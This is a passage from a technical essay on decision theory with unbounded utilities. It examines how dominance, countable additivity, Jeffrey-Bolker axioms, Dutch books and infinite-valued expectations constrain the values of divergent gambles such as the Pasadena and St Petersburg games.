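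Subtracting Ben's contributions from Ana's isolates the failure, because the difference is 0 for every event of the form "first head on toss n" but 9 for the game as a whole. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defended probabilities with the same structure. In a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, all equally likely to win, each ticket has probability 0, although some ticket is certain to win. *Beyond Finite Additivity* describes de Finetti's complaint that countable additivity wrongly prohibits this lottery.

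Ana and Ben do not need to drop countable additivity for probabilities, as de Finetti did. Their chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, and endless tails has probability 0. Their values violate countable additivity only on lotteries that are not integrable, where the ordinary sum does not converge absolutely.

The Pasadena game shows why no choice of value restores countable additivity. If an agent values the game at ln 2, the unfinished part contributes less and less as the tosses continue. But the results can also be listed in an order that makes the terms add up to 1.5. The probability that the result is not among the first k in this order falls to 0 as k grows, while the contribution of the remaining results approaches ln 2 − 1.5, or about −0.81. Countable additivity applies to events in any order, so it holds only if the sum of the terms converges absolutely.

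Decision theorists have debated countable additivity mainly as a rule for probabilities. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, links its failure to two known problems. Agents can fall victim to money pumps, series of trades that drain their money, and they can be indifferent between two acts even when one does better in every state.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, discuss a worry about requiring countable additivity. The reasons for requiring it seem also to support a stronger rule that covers larger infinities: if each event in a collection has probability 0, the probability that at least one of them happens is also 0, however large the collection. A dart thrown at a line breaks this rule, because it has probability 0 of hitting any given point but is certain to hit some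 point. Anyone who requires additivity for countable collections must therefore explain why they don't require it for larger ones.

### Demski's account

Demski lets agents choose the value of T and accepts that countable additivity fails. Demski's 2020 comment on *Weird Things About Money* describes an agent who assigns expectations directly to gambles, subject to consistency requirements. One requirement is that if an outcome with probability p becomes worse by v, the gamble's value must fall by p × v. For example, if T's first prize falls from 1 to −1, Ana must lower her value for T from 7 to 6, and Ben must lower his from −2 to −3.

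This rule compares T with other gambles without determining the value of T. Demski writes that "how I assign value to divergent sums is subjective", because the values of the terms determine the total only if one assumes something like countable additivity. In Demski's example, an agent may value the Pasadena game at any number, as long as the values it assigns to other infinite gambles are consistent with that number. Demski thinks that the St Petersburg lottery must have an infinite value, but that the agent may choose which infinite value.

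If Ana applies the p × v rule to one prize at a time, she can value only gambles that differ from T in finitely many prizes. Adding 1 to every prize changes infinitely many, so however many she works through, infinitely many remain. To conclude that the improved gamble is worth 8, she must apply the rule to the whole game as a single event with probability 1, or adopt another principle that covers infinitely many changes.

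### Values for events instead of worlds

If the extra value belongs to events and not to worlds, it fits naturally in a theory that starts with events. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed such a theory, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In this theory, an agent has preferences between propositions, which describe events. Roughly, the agent prefers A to B if they would welcome the news that A is true more than the news that B is true. Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability.

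Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the theory with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer may or may not get cramp, so the desirability of the swim is an average over the two cases. If a swim without cramp has desirability 10 and a chance of 90%, and a swim with cramp has desirability −20 and a chance of 10%, then the swim has desirability 9 − 2 = 7. In general, if A and B cannot both be true,

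V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Averaging, the central axiom behind this formula, uses no numbers. If an agent prefers A to B, and the two cannot both be true, then the agent must rank "A or B" between them.

A swim with cramp can in turn end in drowning or not, and each of those cases divides further. Bolker assumes that every proposition divides this way without end, so no proposition completely describes a single world. The formula therefore relates the desirabilities of propositions to one another without deriving them from utilities of worlds.

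The recursion for V(Eₙ) is a case of the same formula. "The first toss lands heads" has desirability 1 for both agents, and "the first toss lands tails" has desirability 13 for Ana and −5 for Ben. The two events are equally likely, so the whole game has desirability 7 for Ana and −2 for Ben.

Broome shows that the averaging axiom also excludes propositions with probability 0 and propositions that make an infinite contribution, both of which other theories sometimes allow. If B had probability 0, it would add nothing to the average, so "A or B" would be exactly as good as A rather than between A and B. The ranking therefore leaves out propositions like "the coin lands tails forever". The axiom excludes infinite contributions for a similar reason.

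### Bolker's continuity axiom

Averaging alone would allow Ana's and Ben's values, but Bolker's full set of axioms does not. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains that proving that suitable numbers exist also requires assumptions about continuity. One of these concerns a series of propositions, each of which implies the next. If the agent ranks the proposition that at least one of them is true strictly between B and C, then from some point on the agent must rank every member of the series between B and C as well.

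For T, the relevant propositions are "a head comes within n tosses", which together cover the whole game. Ana values the game at 7, so the axiom requires her values for these propositions to stay between 6 and 8 once n is large enough. But the value of the game, given a head within n tosses, is Sₙ/(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is about −11.3 for ten tosses, 17.5 for eleven, −665 for twenty and 998 for twenty-one. Ben's values for these propositions are the same and do not stay near −2 either, so the axiom excludes T whatever value the agent gives it.

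Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, states Jeffrey's theory in a form that leads to the same result. In this form, probability is countably additive, and a proposition's desirability is the weighted average over any countable list of mutually exclusive cases that cover every possibility. If the cases are "first head on toss 1", "first head on toss 2" and so on, the average for T is the sum that does not converge.

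Applying the averaging formula to infinitely many cases at once excludes T. Countably additive probability is not enough to exclude it, since Ana and Ben have countably additive probabilities too. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, derives such a probability from axioms on belief and preference together.

Jeffrey's theory permits unbounded desirabilities. Broome explains that other theories exclude them because anyone could combine the prizes into a St Petersburg gamble by attaching suitable probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them, so nobody can attach new ones. An agent can recognise prospects worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on if their probabilities fall fast enough, for example by a factor of four each time. The theory fails only for an agent who believes that T, or something like it, might be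 on offer. Joyce doubts that a rational agent could have unbounded preferences, and gives the St Petersburg paradox as a reason.

Accommodating Ana and Ben requires dropping the continuity axiom and using the averaging formula only for finitely many cases. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an introduction to Jeffrey's theory, suggests a version of the theory that does this, though for simplicity rather than to allow divergent lotteries. This version takes the ordinary laws of probability and the averaging formula for two propositions as axioms, and leaves out Bolker's other assumptions.

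Ana's values satisfy this version if we consider only events that contain finitely many of the possible stopping points or leave out finitely many. An event that contains finitely many has an ordinary average. For an event that leaves out finitely many, Ana subtracts the contributions of the missing stopping points from 7 and divides by the event's probability.

The simpler version has to assume the probabilities and desirabilities that Bolker's theorem derives from preferences alone. It also gives up part of what Joyce calls partition invariance, the property that an agent gets the same answer however she divides a prospect into cases. Joyce considers this indispensable, because people facing real decisions can't divide the possibilities finely enough to settle everything they care about. Ana and Ben keep the property for every division into finitely many cases, which covers most of the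 decisions Joyce has in mind.

### Kosoy's criticism

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski had already argued for valuing events directly and against a view Demski calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy.

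Demski's main counterexample is a task in which an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate the utility of every world from its day-by-day record. The program must keep checking days until it finds a press, so it never stops in a world where the agent never presses the button.

An agent that values events can avoid this calculation, because it needs only the probability that it will eventually press the button. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it and 1/4 to pressing it on the first day. The prospect is worth 0 at the start. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3, and the value falls to about −3.3.

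Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed the post and found the case for Jeffrey's framework weak. Demski was motivated partly by the problem that agents care about things like human welfare, not quantum fields, and that their understanding of physics can change. Kosoy agrees that this is a real problem but thinks the framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the result gives useful guidance. Kosoy also argues that the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions, and cites infra-Bayesian physicalism, but admits that this theory has drawbacks.

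Kosoy's other criticism concerns computability. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, by coin flips, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process for any number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, a number that no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Assigning values to events doesn't help, because the value of the relevant event is uncomputable. Kosoy also doubts that a theory of rational agents needs uncomputable utilities, and would prefer to understand the simpler, computable case first.

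Demski later told another reader that the post had combined three separate points: that beliefs can apply directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities seem less strange once they do. Demski called the contrast between the two views "a false dichotomy for illustration", conceding that one could reject computability and keep utilities for worlds. This concession doesn't answer the example of the random program.

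T gives a different reason for valuing events. In the button task, every world has a utility, including the world where nobody presses the button, and an event's value is the ordinary average of those utilities. The only difficulty is calculating it. Ana can easily find V(Eₙ) from V(Eₙ₋₁) by doubling and subtracting, but no average over worlds yields her value of 7, even with unlimited computing power. Kosoy's criticisms of the button example therefore do not apply to T. Kosoy's preference for simple cases does apply, because an agent with bounded utilities never faces a lottery like T.

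### Infinite bets and finite Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski uses a version of this idea to derive the averaging rule, the laws of probability and the expected utility formula for two exclusive propositions. A bookmaker offers the agent trades and then tests whether certain propositions are true. The agent is irrational if the bookmaker can make it regret every possible result. The agent may hold only finitely many kinds of contract at once, so the argument supports finite additivity but not countable additivity.

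A Dutch book of this kind supports the p × v rule. Suppose Ana values T at 7. Under the rule, lowering its first prize from 1 to −1 would reduce its value to 6, but she values the worsened version at 6.5. She starts with T minus a payment of 0.75, which she values at 6.25, so she accepts when a bookmaker offers to exchange it for the worsened version. The bookmaker then offers her a contract that pays 2 if the first toss lands heads, for a price of 0.9. She values the contract at 1, so she buys it. The contract restores the first prize to 1 and leaves her with T minus 0.9, so she has lost 0.15 however the coin lands.

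No such book can exploit the choice of 7 itself. Suppose a bookmaker makes finitely many trades with Ana, involving T and any integrable gambles. The trades add up to an integrable gamble A plus some multiple tT. For a guaranteed loss, A + tT must be negative however the coin lands. If t is not 0, then A must be below −tT in every case, including those where −tT is a huge loss. The losses in A would then have an infinite weighted sum, so A would not be integrable. If t is 0, the result is just A, and Ana would not have accepted a set of trades with a negative expected utility. The same argument applies to Ben.

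A commenter on *Weird Things About Money* objected that Demski believes in infinite bets but not in infinite Dutch books. The commenter found this strange and unphysical, and thought that if it were the best available treatment of infinity, it would be better to abandon infinity. If an agent can hold a gamble with infinitely many prizes, it is hard to see why a bookmaker could not offer infinitely many contracts.

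Demski did not reply in the discussion. De Finetti faced the same difficulty and also counted only finite sets of bets. *Beyond Finite Additivity* describes a Dutch book argument for countable additivity, but the bookmaker needs a bet on every ticket to use it against de Finetti's lottery.

Whether an infinite book against Ana produces a loss can depend on the order of the trades. A bookmaker could sell her T for 7 and then buy back its prizes one at a time, each for its probability-weighted value. After all the trades, the prizes cancel and only the payments remain. Ana has paid 7 and received the terms of the sum for T. Her total can fall or rise without limit, depending on the order in which the bookmaker buys the prizes.

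The commenter also doubted that Demski's framework contains infinite bets at all. The bookmaker can run only finitely many tests, and no finite series of tests is certain to settle an infinite bet. For any such series, some finite bet would produce the same behaviour. If the tests cover only the first ten tosses, Ana treats T exactly like a finite gamble with the same first ten prizes and a prize of 18,773 for ten tails. For Ben, the prize for ten tails would be 9,557. But neither finite gamble matches T in a longer series of tests, because an eleventh toss can change the value of T after the finite gambles have ended. The framework can therefore distinguish T from any given finite bet, although no single series of tests distinguishes T from all of them.

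Finally, the commenter asked why the St Petersburg lottery must have an infinite value, having found no finite Dutch book against an agent who gives it a finite one. The answer depends on whether the coin is tossed until the prize is settled. Suppose an agent values the lottery at 3. A version that pays nothing after five tails is worth 5, so the agent would pay a fee of 1 to swap the full lottery for the shortened one. If the tosses continue until the prize is settled, the agent always ends up at least 1 worse off than if they had kept the full lottery, because the shortened one never pays more.

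In Demski's framework, the bookmaker can stop after five tosses. If all five are tails, the agent has only lost the fee. It would now value the unfinished lottery it gave away at 2⁵ × (3 − 5) = −64, so it does not regret the swap. This valuation is consistent with every finite average, even though the unfinished lottery can yield only gains. Showing that the valuation is a mistake requires comparing the prizes themselves, as dominance does.

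## Which values does dominance rule out?

Dominance rules out every real number as a value for the St Petersburg lottery, but it rules out none for the tripling lottery, T. It also links the values of games that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave unconnected, such as the Pasadena game and an improved version of it.

### Preferring the worse game

Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that an agent can give the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games any finite values without violating the standard axioms. For example, the agent may value Pasadena at 5 and Altadena at 3, even though Altadena always pays one unit more.

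The axioms permit this because no finite combination of the three games is integrable. Turning the Pasadena game into the Altadena game takes infinitely many small improvements, and the independence axiom covers only finitely many.

Some philosophers knew about this freedom but regarded it as a defect. Demski later remarked that few professional philosophers seemed to have noticed it, but by then Fine's paper was in print, and Hájek and Nover had written in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that the preference axioms leave the value of the Pasadena game indeterminate. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover point out that Fine's result lets an agent prefer Pasadena to both of the other games, contrary to dominance. They take this as a reductio of the standard theory and ask for new axioms. Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), also accepts Fine's proof and looks for a further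 constraint in the results of repeated play.

An agent who prefers Pasadena to Altadena can make a single trade that is certain to leave them worse off. If they value Pasadena at 5 and Altadena at 3, they would trade Altadena plus a fee of 1 for Pasadena. Wherever the first head comes, they end up exactly 2 units worse off than without the trade. This argument needs no infinite series of bets, unlike the disputed arguments for countable additivity.

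Mark Colyvan had already recommended dominance in *No expectations* (2006) as a second decision rule for cases where expected utility gives no answer. Dominance ranks Altadena above Pasadena, but it doesn't determine whether an agent should pay 5 units to play either.

Some philosophers doubt that dominance holds for infinite gambles. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, lists Fine among them and quotes a slogan from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that rationality does not require choosing dominant options in infinite cases. Goodsell considers this an overreaction if it covers the ordinary forms of dominance. He proves that stochastic dominance is consistent with unbounded utilities, independence and a complete ranking of all lotteries by constructing such a ranking. Unbounded utilities do conflict with a stronger principle, countable dominance.

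### The range of values for a new gamble

Dominance is easiest to apply to gambles because an agent can compare and add them state by state. Here a state is the toss on which the coin first lands heads. An agent who holds two gambles receives the sum of their prizes in each state. Suppose the value of holding both is the sum of their values, and doubling every prize in a gamble doubles its value. Altadena is Pasadena plus a guaranteed 1, so an agent who values Pasadena at 5 must value Altadena at 6.

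Suppose an agent has valued some gambles, including all guaranteed amounts and every gamble she can build from the valued ones by adding and scaling. She then considers a new gamble, X. A gamble lies below X if it never pays more than X, and above X if it never pays less. Dominance requires the value of X to be no lower than the highest value she has given a gamble below it, and no higher than the lowest value she has given a gamble above it. If there is no highest or lowest value, the bound is the number that the values approach.

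Suppose an agent thinks a die is equally likely to land odd or even but has no opinion about the individual faces. A bet that pays 1 on a six never pays less than 0, and it never pays more than a bet that pays 1 on any even number, which she values at 0.5. She may therefore value the bet on a six at anything from 0 to 0.5.

A value outside the range would violate dominance directly. To see that every value inside it is acceptable, let v be such a value. Every gamble the agent can now build has the form A + tX, where A is a gamble she had already valued and t is a number, and she values it at

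value of (A + tX) = value of A + t × v

The same rule gave T its value, but here the already valued gambles replace the integrable ones. Because the rule is linear, dominance holds throughout if every gamble that never pays less than 0 is worth at least 0. There are three possibilities for such a gamble, A + tX.

- If t is positive, X never pays less than −A/t. So −A/t lies below X, and v is at least as large as its value. Multiplying by t shows that the value of A plus tv is at least 0.
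- If t is negative, the gamble −A/t lies above X, and v is at most its value. Multiplying by t, which reverses the inequality, gives the same result.
- If t is 0, the gamble is A, and the agent's earlier values already satisfied dominance.

### De Finetti's theorem

This rule is a form of de Finetti's fundamental theorem of prevision. "Prevision" is his term for a gamble's fair price, at which an agent would buy or sell any number of units. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, restate the theorem for bounded gambles, whose prizes all lie between two fixed numbers. De Finetti calls prices coherent if no finite set of trades at those prices loses the agent at least some fixed positive amount in every state. According to the theorem, an agent with coherent prices can find a coherent price for one more bounded gamble,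 and the theorem identifies every such price. Repeating this step extends the prices to any collection of bounded gambles.

Both ends of the range are finite for a bounded gamble, since some guaranteed amounts lie below it and others above it. An unbounded gamble may have no guaranteed amounts below it, above it, or on either side. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) gives a version of the theorem for unbounded gambles that also allows infinite prices. In related work, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane note that a gamble with no limit on its gains or its losses always has some coherent price, but that the theorem generally gives only an interval of possible prices.

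The interval's width depends on which gambles the agent has already valued. For the next two games, suppose she has valued every integrable gamble at its expected utility.

### The St Petersburg lottery

Dominance ranks the full St Petersburg game above all its shortened versions, which are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, so no real number is high enough to be the full game's value. Every finite value that Fine's result allows for the game therefore violates dominance. Goodsell points out in *Symmetries of Value* that stochastic dominance ranks the lottery above every possible outcome, which contradicts the Archimedean axiom. An agent with unbounded utilities who accepts dominance must therefore leave the St Petersburg lottery unranked or give it a value that is not a real number.

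The same argument applies to every gamble whose gains have an infinite probability-weighted sum and whose losses have a finite one. It also rules out some values that the axioms allowed. Ana, who values T at 7, could give one value to the case where the first head comes on an odd toss and another to the case where it comes on an even toss. With dominance, the odd case is better than any guaranteed amount and the even case is worse than any, so neither can have a real number as its value. Ana can still value T as a whole at 7, but she can't derive that from real values for the two cases.

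### The tripling lottery

T's losses, weighted by their probabilities, have an infinite sum, and so do its gains. A gamble that never pays more than T loses at least as much whenever T loses, so its weighted losses also have an infinite sum and it is not integrable. A gamble that never pays less than T gains at least as much whenever T gains, so it is not integrable either. Since no integrable gamble dominates T or is dominated by it, dominance allows the agent to give T any real value.

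The same is true of Pasadena, whose gains and losses also both have infinite sums. Dominance allows an agent to value Pasadena at 5 or minus a million as well as at the natural logarithm of 2, which is the sum of its terms in their usual order. The agent only has to adjust the value of Altadena accordingly.

Choosing a value for T settles the values of many gambles on the same coin. If T is worth 7, adding 1 to every prize gives a gamble worth 8. T's mirror image, M, is worth −7, because someone who holds both T and M receives 0 in every state. Halving every loss in T while keeping its gains produces a gamble better than any guaranteed amount, because the improvement is a gamble with only gains, and their weighted sum is infinite.

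These conclusions depend on adding gambles state by state, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not require. Suppose instead that an agent values lotteries, so that her values respect mixtures, and that she accepts stochastic dominance. Let T + 1 be the lottery T with 1 added to every prize. The axioms alone let her value T at 7 and T + 1 at −100, but dominance rules this out. Adding 1 to only the first n prizes raises the value of T by 1 − 1/2ⁿ. T + 1 dominates each of the resulting lotteries, so it must be worth at least 8 − 1/2ⁿ for every n, and therefore at least 8.

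It could also be worth 100. No mixture of T with integrable lotteries sets an upper limit on its value, because improving infinitely many of T's prizes means moving probability between ever larger prizes, and the resulting change is not integrable. The value of M can also still be chosen freely, so an agent of this kind can value both T and M at 7. Dominance alone does not imply that one extra unit in every case is worth exactly one unit, which requires an additional principle about adding prizes.

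Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* contains a similar result for a lottery that pays 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ, each with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some complete rankings of all lotteries that satisfy independence and stochastic dominance place this two-sided St Petersburg lottery above every outcome. Others place it below every outcome, and for any chosen outcome, there is a ranking that makes the lottery exactly as good as that outcome. Goodsell constructs these rankings by cutting off gains at one level and losses at another, then letting both levels grow.

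Each prize in the two-sided lottery contributes ½ or −½ to the expected utility. If the cut-offs always keep 14 more gains than losses, the total is always 7. If the number of extra gains keeps growing, the total grows without limit. The prizes are symmetric around 0, but these axioms don't require symmetric cut-offs.

### A convergent sum that dominance does not enforce

So far the agent has valued every integrable gamble at its expected utility. Suppose instead that she has valued only bounded gambles. She considers a game that pays 1.5ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The game's expected utility is 3/4 + 9/16 + 27/64 + … = 3.

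A shortened version that pays nothing after n tails is bounded and worth 3 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ), which is about 2.29 for five tosses, 2.83 for ten and 2.99 for twenty. The full game dominates every shortened version, and their values approach 3, so dominance excludes every value less than 3. No bounded gamble dominates the full game, because the game's prizes eventually exceed any fixed amount. The agent may therefore value the game at 3 or any higher number.

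If she chooses 10, the value of the rest of the game after each tail follows from linearity, as it did for T.

| Tails so far | Next prize | Expected utility of the rest | Value of the rest if the game is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 22.8 | 246.8 |
| 10 | 86.5 | 173.0 | 7,341.0 |

She overvalues the game by 7 at the start and by 7,168 after ten tails. Dominance never rules out her valuations, even if they are wrong, because the rest of the game still has no highest prize.

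Dominance does require the value of a bounded gamble to equal its convergent sum. If all the prizes of an infinite game lie between 0 and 1, the part that remains after n tosses adds between 0 and 1/2ⁿ to the game's value. As n grows, the range of possible values for the game shrinks to the sum. Dominance therefore excludes the agent in Mennen's example who values every outcome at 0 but an infinite lottery over those outcomes at 1, because a guaranteed 0 is at least as good as every outcome of that lottery.

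If an agent has valued only bounded gambles, dominance doesn't restrict the value she gives to a gamble that is unbounded both above and below. For example, the game with payoffs 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on has an expected utility of 2/9, but no bounded gamble lies below or above it, so she may give it any real value, just as she may with T. The two games differ only once she decides to value gambles by their expected utility whenever the sum converges, which is an assumption beyond dominance.

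### What it costs to depart from a convergent sum

An agent who values the 1.5ⁿ game at 10 cannot assign a real value to some games whose prizes grow slightly faster. One such game pays n × 1.5ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. Its expected utility series also converges, to 12. From toss N onwards, each of its prizes is at least N times the corresponding prize of the first game. For this agent, the part of the first game from toss N onwards contributes more than 7 for every N. The faster game must therefore be worth more than 7N for every N, and no real number is that large.

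The same construction works against any overvalued game with only gains and a convergent sum. One can always multiply the terms of such a sum by factors that grow without limit, but slowly enough that the new sum still converges. The new game has a finite expected utility but no permitted real value. A gamble with both gains and losses is the difference between two games with only gains, so the result extends to it. An agent who follows expected utility for finite gambles must therefore follow it for all integrable gambles if she accepts dominance, adds gambles state by state and gives every integrable gamble a real value.

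This argument defends convergent sums without simply assuming them. But it requires every integrable gamble to have a real value, which is a limited version of the Archimedean axiom. Someone who has given up that axiom because of the St Petersburg lottery may ask why it should hold for integrable gambles.

### Goodsell's continuity condition

Goodsell's theory does not assume the Archimedean axiom for lotteries. It assumes a complete and transitive ranking, independence, stochastic dominance, and expected utility for finite lotteries. These principles do not quite imply expected utility for every integrable lottery.

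The example lottery pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ and has an expected utility of 2. Goodsell compares lotteries by reducing every prize above some cap to the cap itself, limiting losses in the same way, and then raising the cap. One lottery ranks at least as high as another if its capped expected utility is at least as high for every cap above some level. With a cap of 10, the example is worth 2 − 1/512. Raising the cap brings this value closer to 2, but it never reaches 2, so the lottery ranks below a guaranteed 2. It ranks above any smaller guaranteed amount, such as 1.999.

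This method leaves some lotteries unranked, but Goodsell uses an ultrafilter to complete the ranking without changing this result. A variant that ignores differences shrinking to zero makes the lottery exactly as good as 2. Both rankings satisfy all the principles, so the principles neither imply nor rule out expected utility for integrable lotteries.

In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell argues that decision theorists should not assume the stronger form of expected utility. Independence lets an agent separate finitely many outcomes from a lottery and add up their contributions. Adding up infinitely many at once is a further step, much like the step to countable dominance, which anyone with unbounded utilities already has reason to distrust. *Symmetries of Value* is more favourable to the stronger form, and describes L1 continuity, which allows the step from finite to infinite sums, as a very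 natural addition to the theory.

Under L1 continuity, which measures the distance between lotteries by the average difference between their matched prizes, finite lotteries can determine the value of an infinite one. Changing the example lottery to pay 0 after ten tails lowers its expected utility by about 0.012. Raising the first prize, which has a probability of one half, from 1 to about 1.023 restores the loss. The resulting finite lottery has an expected utility of exactly 2, so it is as good as a guaranteed 2, and it lies within about 0.024 of the full lottery. Later cut-offs give finite lotteries that are even closer to the full lottery and also exactly as good as 2. By L1 continuity, the full lottery is therefore at least as good as 2, which rules out the ranking that placed it slightly lower.

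The condition also rules out a value of 10 for the 1.5ⁿ game, but it may not persuade an agent who holds that value. The condition treats the game as close to its shortened versions because the prizes they leave out, weighted by probability, add up to very little. The agent thinks those prizes are worth at least 7 however late the game is cut off, so she has no reason to accept that measure of closeness.

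## Can infinite numbers supply the missing values?

Infinite numbers can give the St Petersburg lottery a value, which no real number can do without violating dominance. But they don't determine what that value is, and they leave an agent with even more ways to value the tripling lottery, T. An agent who uses exact infinite values also faces a new conflict, and must either treat two gambles differently although they offer the same chances of the same prizes, or accept that doubling every prize does not double a gamble's value.

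### Arithmetic with infinite numbers

An agent who ranks the St Petersburg lottery above every guaranteed amount violates the Archimedean axiom. For example, she prefers a gamble that offers any chance of a lottery ticket, however small, and a prize of 1 otherwise, to a guaranteed prize of 2. No mixture of the ticket and the prize of 1 is exactly as good to her as the guaranteed 2, so her preferences also violate continuity.

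The symbol ∞ is too coarse to serve as the ticket's value. Both ∞ + 1 and half of ∞ equal ∞, so the agent could not prefer the ticket to a 50% chance of winning it, or prefer an improved version of the game to the original.

An ordered field makes these distinctions. It is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, divide (except by 0) and compare numbers by the usual rules. The real numbers are one example. A larger ordered field also contains a number ω that exceeds every real number. Because the usual rules apply to ω, the field must also contain ω − 1,000, ω/2, 2ω + 3 and ω², which are all infinite, and 1/ω, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

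One of these numbers is larger than another if subtracting the second from the first leaves a positive number. For example, 2ω − 1,000,000 is larger than ω + 5 because the difference, ω − 1,000,005, is positive and infinite. To check that the system is consistent, one can read ω as a variable n and each number as a fraction of two polynomials in n. One fraction counts as larger than another if it is larger for every sufficiently large n.

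If the St Petersburg ticket is worth ω, a half chance of it is worth ω/2, and the ticket plus a guaranteed 1 is worth ω + 1. A one-in-a-million chance of the ticket is worth ω/1,000,000, so the agent would give up any finite amount for it. She can restore a form of continuity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. A lottery that gives the ticket with probability 1/(ω − 1) and a prize of 1 otherwise is worth exactly 2.

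### Infinite gains minus infinite losses

Let G be the gamble that pays T's gains when T wins and 0 when T loses. Let H be the gamble that pays 0 when T wins and the size of T's loss when T loses. T is then G minus H. By dominance, G and H are each worth more than any real number, so Ana, who values T at 7, could not have reached that value by subtracting a real value for H from a real value for G.

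With infinite numbers, Ana can assign the missing values. If she values H at ω and G at ω + 7, then T is worth 7 to her. Ben can value H at ω and G at ω − 2, which makes T worth −2 to him. Infinite numbers also work for the conditional values. The first head comes on an odd toss with probability 2/3, and Ana then values the game at (3/2)(ω + 7). It comes on an even toss with probability 1/3, and she then values the game at −3ω. The weighted average is ω + 7 − ω = 7.

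Dominance permits any pair of positive infinite values for G and H, because they pay on different tosses and no integrable gamble can make up for the losses of either one. So an agent can also value T as infinitely good by assigning ω to H and ω² to G, or as infinitely bad by swapping those values. She could even value T at 7 + 1/ω, which is better than a guaranteed 7 but worse than any larger real amount. She is no longer limited to real values for T, and two agents who both value T at 7 can disagree about the values of G and H.

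### Pedersen and Alexander's theorem

Pedersen and Alexander prove that an agent who has preferences about only a few gambles can extend them to all the others if her preferences are coherent, in a sense that generalises de Finetti's.

In their theory, an agent who finds f at least as good as g is committed to giving up g in exchange for f. She may have to make finitely many such exchanges at once, each multiplied by any positive number. Her preferences are incoherent if, for some set of exchanges, she gives up at least as much as she receives in every state, and at least one of these conditions also holds:

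- she strictly preferred what she received in one of the exchanges;
- the total she gives up dominates the total she receives.

An agent who prefers the Pasadena game to the Altadena game fails the test with a single exchange. The first condition also rules out conflicting preferences that don't lose the agent anything. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a contract that pays 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails to having nothing, and would also accept the reverse contract for free. The two contracts cancel, so she ends up where she started, even though she strictly preferred taking the first contract.

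The theory permits several meanings of "dominates" in the second condition. De Finetti's standard counts only a loss of at least some fixed amount in every state, so a bet on a coin landing tails forever may be worth nothing. A stricter standard also counts a loss in some states with no gain in any other. The bet must then have an infinitesimal value, greater than zero but less than any positive real number.

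This definition does not require the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive or Archimedean, or the gambles to be bounded. Pedersen and Alexander show that coherent preferences over any collection of gambles extend to coherent preferences over any larger collection. They also show that a complete and transitive ranking is coherent exactly when an expectation with values in some ordered field represents it, provided that the ranking covers every guaranteed amount and every gamble formed by adding and scaling gambles it covers. The expectation of f + g is then the expectation of f plus the expectation of g.

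The theorem applies to both Ana and Ben because their values for T and the integrable gambles do not violate dominance. Each can therefore extend these values to every gamble on the same coin, including the St Petersburg gamble, without changing the value they give T.

Pedersen and Alexander's main result describes the numbers that such an agent needs. It sorts gambles into size classes, where two gambles belong to the same class if some multiple of each outweighs the other. The guaranteed amounts belong to one class, and the St Petersburg gamble to a higher one. Each class corresponds to a power of an infinitesimal number ε, and a gamble's value is a series of these powers with real coefficients, such as

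3ε⁻¹ + 7 + 2ε.

If we write ω for ε⁻¹, this becomes 3ω + 7 + 2/ω. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient in the largest class where their coefficients differ. So 3ω + 7 exceeds 3ω − 2, because 7 exceeds −2, and 4ω − 1,000 exceeds both. The powers of ω need not be whole numbers, because there may be classes between any two, such as the class of √ω between those of 1 and ω. If all the gambles belong to one class, the series reduce to real numbers.

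The proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. Like the Hamel basis construction, it therefore gives no way to calculate the value of an arbitrary gamble.

### What remains for the agent to choose

Suppose the St Petersburg gamble, X, is the only infinite gamble an agent has considered. She can combine it with integrable gambles and guaranteed amounts. Of two such combinations, she must prefer the one that contains more of X, and if they contain equal amounts, the one whose integrable part has the higher expected utility. This ranking is the same whether she values X at ω, 2ω or ω². The choice of number affects her preferences only when she compares X with something else of infinite value.

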